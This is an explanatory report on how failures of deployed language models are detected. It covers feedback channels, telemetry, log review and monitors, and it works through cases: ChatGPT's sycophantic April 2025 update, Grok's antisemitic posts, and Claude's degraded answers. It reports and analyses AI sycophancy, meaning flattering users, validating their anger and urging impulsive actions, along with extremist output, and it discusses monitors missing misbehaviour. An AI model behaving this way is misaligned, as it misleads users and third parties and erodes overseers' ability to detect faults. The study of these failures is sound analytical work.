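# How failures of deployed language models become known

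## What it takes for a failure to be noticed

A language model is a program that replies in text to a typed request, called a prompt. The reply may be a recipe or a few hundred lines of code. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have made these exchanges part of everyday life. ChatGPT alone served about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, by a count that Potts and Sudhof cite in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). Some of the replies are wrong and some do harm. The developer can correct only the failures it finds out about, and they are harder to discover than failures in most software.

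When an ordinary program crashes, the operating system records where in the code it stopped and often offers to send that record to the manufacturer. Web servers attach a numeric status code to every reply, and engineers set alarms on the codes that mean an error. A language model that states the wrong dose of a medicine sets off none of these alarms, because the server delivers the text with code 200, which means success. The wrong answer is also as fluent as a correct one. A navigation app can compare its predicted arrival time with the actual one when the car stops, but when someone asks a chatbot about a tenancy contract and closes the window, no later event shows the system whether its answer was right.

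### By whose standard

A failure is an output or action that falls short of the developer's stated standard, or that harms the user or someone else. The standard is usually a written document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether its models follow that document. But a reply can follow the document and still leave the user worse off, or please the user and harm a third party. Suppose a landlord is happy with a notice that a chatbot drafted, but the notice misstates the tenant's rights. The tenant is the one with reason to complain, but never saw the conversation and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

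A silent error is a failure that the user does not recognise. Often the answer is false and the user believes it. In another common form, which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) calls the silent mismatch, the reply is competent but serves a different goal from the user's, and is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it.

Potts and Sudhof tried to count failures that users did not complain about. They drew 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and had a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, label them. It marked 62,557 as containing a failure. In 79% of those the failure was "invisible", meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% it was visible, and 9% were mixed. "Invisible" is a wider category than "silent" because it can include mistakes that the user noticed but did not mention.

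The 79% figure needs some care. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The labels also came from a model and may be wrong. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with 94% of them, but both models used the same summary of tags, which makes agreement more likely even if the labels are wrong. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, almost inevitably, because no user replied to the new answers.

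### From failure to knowledge

A failure's observability is the extent to which people who can act on it can learn of it from the traces it leaves. There are six steps between a failure and general knowledge of it.

1. **Perception.** Someone sees that the output is wrong or harmful. This may be the user, a third party or an employee who reads the conversation months later.
2. **Record.** Something survives that another person can examine, such as a stored conversation or a screenshot.
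3. **Delivery.** The record reaches someone able to act on it, which in most cases means someone at the developer.
4. **Pattern.** Somebody recognises that the case is one of many. A model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so a single bad reply looks like bad luck.
5. **Cause.** Somebody traces the harm or complaint to a particular model, change or conversation. The name for this is attribution.
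6. **Disclosure.** The developer, or whoever else has found out, tells the people affected or the public.

The order can vary. A reviewer who reads old logs starts from the record and perceives the failure afterwards.

Attribution is difficult because much can change in a product while its name stays the same. The developer, or a company that builds on the model, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. Changing one line of it can alter millions of replies. In a model update, the developer replaces the model with a newly trained version. In an A/B test, the developer gives different versions to two groups of users and compares the results, so two people who type the same prompt at the same time may be using different models without knowing it.

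Two delays measure how well the whole process works. Detection lag is the time between a failure and when someone who can act on it recognizes it, so a user who notices on the first day but tells nobody does not shorten it. Disclosure lag is the time from that recognition until the people affected or the public are told.

### Four channels

Users report failures through a thumbs-down button, a form or a complaint typed into the conversation. To do so, they must first notice the failure and then take the trouble to report it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to useful feedback. One is verifiability, since users who cannot check an answer cannot tell whether there is a failure to report. They also cite WildFeedback, a dataset in which 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4%, contained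 any feedback in the text. Much of it was little more than "wrong", which is of little use to an engineer looking for a pattern. Some complaints have causes other than a failure, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers badly written prompts and refusals by the model as possible reasons for a user's displeasure. The lack of feedback is also partly due to interface design. When Sharma and colleagues gave 20 people an interface built to help them comment, the participants commented more often and more usefully than with ordinary ChatGPT.

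Social media lets users make a failure public without going through the developer. It works well for failures that fit in a screenshot and affect many people in the same week, because strangers can then compare notes and see the pattern. Few people will post a conversation about an illness or a marriage, so it works badly for failures there. Public posts most often fall short in identifying the cause, since a screenshot seldom shows the system prompt, the model version or the earlier messages. After the troubled launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, users complained loudly in public, but the explanation came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Built In's *What Can We Learn From the Messy ChatGPT-5 Rollout?* reports his explanation that, among other things, an "autoswitcher", the component that chooses which model answers, had been out of action.

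Telemetry is data that a product records automatically about its use, such as ratings, retries, errors and session length. It covers all users, including those who would never file a report. It is useful for detecting differences between two versions in an A/B test, but poor for recognizing failures. Potts and Sudhof found that the most frequent kind of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves with the need unmet. The session length can be identical to that of a user who got what they came for. Ratings also count a bad answer as a success if users like it.

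In log review, people or a model read stored conversations or agent actions to find failures (an agent is a model that operates software tools as well as replying). It can find failures that nobody has reported. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, advise starting with a random sample, then using existing tests and searches for unusual cases to pick out more. People cannot read billions of messages, so developers use a grader, a language model instructed to judge whether a conversation contains a given failure. OpenAI claims in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors its most advanced models across "most internal and external deployment settings". Log review misses a failure if the user or a privacy rule has removed the conversation, or if the grader has no description of the failure or cannot recognise it.

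*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives some experimental evidence of that last weakness. The researchers had models revise their answers with and without a user's comment. On real conversations, the comment raised the rate at which revisions fixed the problem by 16% to 27%. When a model had failed to improve its answer without the comment, a strong model acting as judge often failed to identify the answer that was actually corrected. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labelling model was far more capable than the models whose work it labelled, an advantage that a developer monitoring its newest product lacks.

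### A worked example

The following figures are invented to show how the steps multiply. A product gives 1,000,000 answers, about half a minute of ChatGPT's traffic at the 2025 rate. Of these answers, 2%, or 20,000, are materially wrong. Users notice 30% of these failures, or 6,000, and report 1% of those they notice. The developer therefore receives 60 reports, one for every 333 failures.

| Assumption changed | Failures | Noticed | Reported | Share of failures reported |
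|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.3% |
| 4% of answers are wrong | 40,000 | 12,000 | 120 | 0.3% |
| Users notice every failure | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| Users report 10% of what they notice | 20,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 3% |
| Users report 0.1% of what they notice | 20,000 | 6,000 | 6 | 0.03% |
| Users report everything they notice | 20,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 30% |

The number of reports is the product of these factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the reports. Noticing can rise only from 30% to 100%, a little over threefold, while reporting could rise a hundredfold, so raising the reporting rate could increase reports the most. But the noticing rate limits how many errors users can report. Even if every user who saw a mistake reported it, 14,000 silent errors would remain, and a better report button would not reduce that number.

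Estimating the number of failures from the 60 reports is harder, because the developer doesn't know what share of failures users notice or what share of those they report. If users notice 60% of failures and report 5% of those, 60 reports mean 2,000 failures. If they notice 10% and report 0.2% of those, the same 60 reports mean 300,000 failures, or nearly a third of all answers. The developer therefore cannot determine prevalence, the share of answers, conversations or users in which a failure occurs, from a count of complaints alone.

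User reports can also fail to reveal that a model has become worse. Say an update adds another 20,000 wrong answers per million, of a subtle kind that only 5% of users notice. Reports rise from 60 to 70, but chance alone moves a count of 60 by seven or eight in either direction. A reviewer who read 1,000 random answers and recognised every error would find about 20 errors before the update and about 40 after it, which is hard to miss. But user reports are better than random sampling at revealing rare, glaring failures. Suppose something outrageous happens ten times in a million answers, every affected user notices, and one in ten complains. The developer can expect one report, while a random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of containing even one instance.

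### Wide use as a way of finding failures

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from their use. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's reasoning that lessons from the current system help make the next one safe, and that society gains time to adapt. OpenAI's more recent *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also defends the practice, arguing that tests before release remain essential but "deployment reveals behaviors they miss". The company had given some staff a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its tests had not captured. It wrote new tests based on those failures before restoring limited access.

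The example is good evidence for close watching but weaker evidence for wide release, because the model was in limited, monitored use inside the company, where the people affected and the people able to fix it were colleagues. OpenAI also acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

Critics such as the AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubt that the failures that surface are the ones that matter. In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They fix some faults but also stop the program from reporting the rest, and those problems "are not seen, and therefore not iterated upon". Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training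 language models, has the same effect. People judge outputs and training favours those they judged good, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones people overlook. He also gives the example of leaded petrol, which worked well in engines but whose harm became apparent only after decades of large-scale use. One objection is that companies hide problems from themselves all the time and the world survives. Wentworth answers that important problems only sometimes become public, usually after a disaster, and that humanity has survived them only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century capabilities.

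David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, objects to learning from failures rather than to failures staying hidden. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his essay in The Atlantic, which says this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the systems are becoming too powerful for this to be tolerable. Even immediate detection would not meet his objection if the first failure were bad enough. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

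Wentworth's objection is easier to check because it predicts which failures come to light late or by accident. It can be tested against eight cases, ranging from an April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users to AI agents that acted on other people's systems.

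## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. All users had it by the end of Friday, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately that the new version praised whatever they typed. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

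Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two posts about the episode, that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the model failed by OpenAI's own standard.

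OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published its shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on Tuesday 29 April and the longer one on Friday 2 May. The detection lag was about three days, counting from the first users on Thursday, and the disclosure lag was at most two more days.

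Those figures start at the release, but some of OpenAI's staff had doubts about the model before any customer used it.

### The checks before launch

Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI's longer post describes the checks each candidate has to go through, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report some of the results.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
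|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert testing | Staff who know the Model Spec talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
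| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and excessive agreement | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

The winning candidate was called HH internally. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disliked HH. One member said it felt off, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

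OpenAI described a vaguer warning than its employees later recalled. It says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts can be true, since the company also says that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If the testers named sycophancy, people able to act on it knew about the problem before launch and made the wrong decision. If the testers only felt that something was off, the company also partly failed to detect the problem. The employees were looking back after seven months and may recall a clearer warning than they gave, while OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and had some reason to describe a milder one.

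OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, even though some testers felt that the model was off. The programmer Willison (2025), writing on his blog about *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks that this was the biggest mistake. It probably was, but that is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI does not report how often its testers say that a model feels off when nothing is wrong with it. If they raise such false alarms about every second release, ignoring them in April was less careless than it looks.

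OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

### Why the ratings hid the fault

ChatGPT's ratings did not merely fail to reveal the flattery. They probably helped to cause it, and then made it look like an improvement.

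In the last phase of training, the model replies to sample prompts, reward signals score the replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether a reply is correct, follows the Model Spec and is liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

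An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If training uses a weighted average, with weight *w* on thumbs, then:

- the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- the flattering reply scores 0.7 + 0.1*w*

The two replies score the same when *w* is 0.25. At 0.2 the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.72, but at 0.3 the flattering one does, 0.73 to 0.71. Training then rewards flattery even though the main signal alone still gives the frank reply a higher score.

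OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, and the A/B test could not correct this because it also measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. A larger test would not have helped, because users did like the model and more data would only have made OpenAI more certain of it.

How much the thumbs data contributed to the problem is less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, too much weight on exchanges users had liked. OpenAI's published account is more tentative. The update also included changes to memory (ChatGPT's use of information from earlier conversations) and fresher training data, and the company thought each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial individually. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently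 not trained on them before, but the shorter post mentions thumbs data as a normal part of teaching the models.

Some evidence also suggests that sycophancy begins earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. It tested whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

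So removing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would probably not have made ChatGPT frank. But this is weaker evidence about why the April version flattered so much more than the one before it. A model can learn to flatter from example conversations early in training and still become noticeably more flattering when a developer changes the rewards.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

OpenAI's explanation depends on the premise that users reward agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint with two experiments and 1,604 participants. Their paper of the same title in the journal *Science* (2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

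They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other Reddit users had judged that the poster behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder cites a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

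In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, those whose chatbot had affirmed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose chatbot had not. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

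The other two experiments used imaginary disputes, and the effects on people's judgement were larger. Those effects didn't change significantly with the tone of the advice, warm or neutral, or with whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI system, even though they trusted the supposed AI less. In letters to the other party in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after reading unflattering advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

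The live experiment closely resembles an A/B test that measures how highly people rate the answers and whether they intend to return. A product team with only those measures would choose the flattering model. Cheng and colleagues could see the harm because they also asked participants about the quarrel, which thumbs ratings don't capture. Participants were little help in spotting the harm, and often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

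The experiments are a limited guide to ChatGPT's users. All the participants were English speakers in the United States, and each had a single short encounter. The researchers also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval. The preference for flattery over a tactful, balanced answer could be smaller, although a product update can win an A/B test without a large preference.

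### What people share

The A/B test measured how the average user responded to the flattery, but the public complaints came from the most annoyed users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 had been irritated enough to post about the update, there would have been 50,000 posts, and the average rating could still have gone up. An A/B test with 10,000 people would have included about one of these critics.

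The flattery was also unusually easy to share. ChatGPT's praise for a soggy cereal cafe fits in one screenshot and needs no explanation. Anybody could check the claim by inventing a terrible business plan, and because everyone had received the same version within two days, many got the same kind of answer, which quickly showed that the first screenshot was not a fluke. The replies were also funny, so people shared them for fun, including people who would never have filled in a feedback form. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) shows that by Sunday 27 April an X user had reposted a Reddit user's screenshot and called GPT-4o "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone".

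The same qualities make social media a poor sample of what a model does. People share the most ridiculous answer they get and leave out the dull ones. OpenAI could learn from the posts that the model gave absurd answers, but not how often. The posts also exposed silly praise much better than the other behaviour on OpenAI's list. If a chatbot warmly supports someone's anger at a relative, that person has nothing funny to share and may not think anything went wrong.

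Public replies make detection faster still. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and made broad generalisations about people with Jewish surnames, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Anyone could read these posts on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's account that the faulty change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement on 8 July, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find the problem quickly.

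Grok's failure differed from ChatGPT's in visibility as well as speed. Anyone, including the people Grok insulted, could see the insults, so the failure could become known even if the person who had typed the prompt didn't object. In ChatGPT, only the person enjoying the flattery saw it. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI froze Grok's public account but left private chats open. If the private chats had a similar fault, strangers could not see it there.

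As with the launch of GPT-5, only the company could explain what had gone wrong. On 9 July Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later blamed an update outside the language model that had restored old instructions and made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

### The milder version that stayed

We partly know what would have happened if the April update had flattered people only a little more than the version before it, because that earlier version was sycophantic too. OpenAI had released it in late March under the internal name GG. When Altman admitted that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying", he was referring to "the last couple of" updates, which included GG.

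On 28 April, OpenAI returned to GG, which had been in use for about four weeks without forcing a rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI told the public that people now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", which was true in comparison with HH. The company also adjusted GG's system prompt, but GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August.

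In March, Altman and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. A few of these emails may predate GG, since several updates that spring had changed the chatbot's manner. The emails were a warning, but they did not look like one because the senders were delighted, and most channels for user reports are built to collect complaints.

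The other channels would have been no better at detecting a mild shift. Telemetry would have shown satisfied users who came back more often. Log review would have missed it because OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for psychological distress. Few users would have joked on social media about compliments that were only slightly warmer than last month's. Users also lose their point of comparison when a change is gradual, whereas in April they could remember how ChatGPT had talked to them earlier in the week.

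A/B tests can also miss gradual change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Suppose, for illustration, that each update raised the share of replies containing undeserved praise by two percentage points, from 10% to 20% in total. If each test compared the new version only with the previous one, none would show more than a two-point rise, and each would show slightly happier users. Someone would have to count undeserved praise the same way every time and keep the old results to see that the share had doubled.

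This part of the episode fits Wentworth's objection best. OpenAI withdrew the version that people found ridiculous and kept one that many of them found charming. The mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries connect with ChatGPT in those months took much longer to become known.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact) or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its shorter post, it had already said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

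The clearest results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. This time OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

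The second measurement fills a gap from April because it can detect flattery in real conversations before anyone objects. But OpenAI called these online figures preliminary and did not say what share of GPT-4o's replies had been sycophantic, so after a 69% reduction the fault could be rare or still fairly common. A model trained with a sycophancy score may also learn to avoid only the flattery that the score detects, and an evaluation that relies on a similar score could miss the rest. HH similarly did well on the ratings that had shaped it.

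Outside evidence is valuable for that reason, and the available evidence points the same way. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises two studies that The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026. Researchers from City University of New York, King's College London and elsewhere found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

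Reddit users cited in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* disagree about whether ChatGPT has become less flattering. Some think it flatters much less than it did, others see no change, and others suspect that the flattery has become harder to detect. The magazine's writer ran five small tests. In one, she told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed "with part of that". When she claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes". One pair of answers proves little, but a user who had made only one of the claims would not have seen that ChatGPT agreed, at least in part, with both.

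It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block a launch when testers are uneasy but the numbers are good, because the public may never learn of a model held back for this reason. The pressure to launch anyway has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and a memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

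OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but kept it available to paying customers after users protested. Telecinco's *ChatGPT apaga, definitivamente, su modelo de lenguaje más polémico* (2026) reported that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. Only 0.1% of customers, roughly 800,000 people, were still using it.

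## Claude's degraded answers in 2025 and 2026

The faults that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025 at first affected fewer than 1% of requests to one model, whereas the flattering version of ChatGPT reached every user and pleased many of them. Someone who complained online about Claude could easily hear from others for whom it was working as usual. Anthropic took about a month to find and fix the oldest of these faults. A new series of complaints began in March 2026, and the company took seven weeks to explain them in full.

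After each episode, Anthropic published a postmortem, an engineering report on what went wrong. *A postmortem of three recent issues* appeared on 17 September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on 23 April 2026. Each describes three separate faults. These are the company's own accounts, and outsiders cannot check the percentages in them.

| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | What users saw |
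|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | Erratic answers, mainly from Haiku 3.5 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | A less intelligent Claude Code |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices |
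| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

### August and September 2025

The misrouting resulted from Anthropic's work on servers for a new feature, a context window of one million tokens, which would let Claude take in about a million word fragments at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to these servers by mistake and received worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its servers, which accidentally sent many more short conversations to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

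Those percentages understate how many people the fault reached. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one programmer could repeatedly get bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud were mostly unaffected. On Amazon's service, the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

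The corrupted output was easier to recognise. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the answer, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The compiler fault was much harder to diagnose. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and drawing one at random from the likely candidates. On Google's TPU chips, some of Anthropic's calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. The two sets of calculations could rank different tokens as most probable, and this mismatch sometimes removed the most probable token from the draw. A model completing "The capital of France is" might lose "Paris" as an option and produce a less likely token instead.

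Anthropic had noticed one form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Because of the bug, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and even switching on the debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour.

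Users began to complain in early August, and by the end of the month their complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. The detection lag for the misrouting was about three weeks if counted to the start of the investigation, or 30 days if counted to the repair. On 9 September Anthropic told users about two faults in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and described both as resolved. But the compiler fault was still affecting another model, Opus 3. Engineers noticed user reports that fitted the fault and undid the change on that model on 12 September.

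### March and April 2026

In 2026 the faults were in the product built around the model, mainly in Claude Code. The model itself and the service through which other companies' software calls it worked properly.

Claude can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer. In February, Claude Code used high effort with the new Opus 4.6 model, and some users complained that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic made medium effort the default. In its tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Many then complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and on 7 April the company restored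 high effort.

The deletion of Claude's reasoning began as an attempt to save time and tokens. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. The system also keeps a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, to make the next request cheaper, but discards it when the user has been away for a while. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returned to a 900,000-token session after an hour's break could use a significant part of their allowance on one message.

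Anthropic's engineers decided to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made the program delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Each deletion also made the cache useless, which probably explains other users' complaints that their allowances were running out too fast. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

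The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, a wordier model than the one before it. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls (the steps in which Claude opens a file or runs a program) to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no harm. It ran a broader set of evaluations only because users had been complaining about other problems for weeks. While investigating those complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed that the limit lowered performance by 3%. They removed the limit four days after its release.

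### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Evaluations of Claude in 2025 missed some of its mistakes. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, Claude may write a line of broken code, run it, see the error and correct it. An evaluation that checks only the finished program records a success, even though a user saw the mistake and had to wait for the fix.

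In 2026 many of the staff were also using a different version of Claude Code from the customers, one built for testing new features. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. Engineers also tried the public version, but a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions there. The faulty code had already passed reviews by people and software and several kinds of automated test. The bug began only after an hour's pause, so a test without one could not trigger it.

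A small general decline is hard to measure, even for people looking for one. Marginlab, a public tracker, runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a day's score has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, while 1,400 tasks are enough to detect a change of 2.3 points. The length limit lasted four days, enough time for 200 tasks. By similar arithmetic, the tracker could have detected a change of roughly seven points in that time, but could not have confirmed a three-point drop.

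Users had some advantages in noticing the degraded answers. Programmers who use a tool all day remember how it handled similar work last week, and they can see whether their code runs. Users also tried far more combinations of model, task and working habit than any test suite. But these advantages depend on someone watching the output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

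Users reported different symptoms. In late August 2025, one person might see Thai characters, another an inexplicably poor answer and a third nothing unusual. In April 2026, someone who never left a session idle would not have encountered the deletion bug. Because several faults overlapped and did not affect everyone equally, Anthropic saw what looked like random, inconsistent degradation rather than a single problem.

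Privacy rules further slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. An engineer who saw an angry post on social media might therefore be unable to read the conversation behind it. The rules protect people who have told Claude things they would not tell an engineer, but they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

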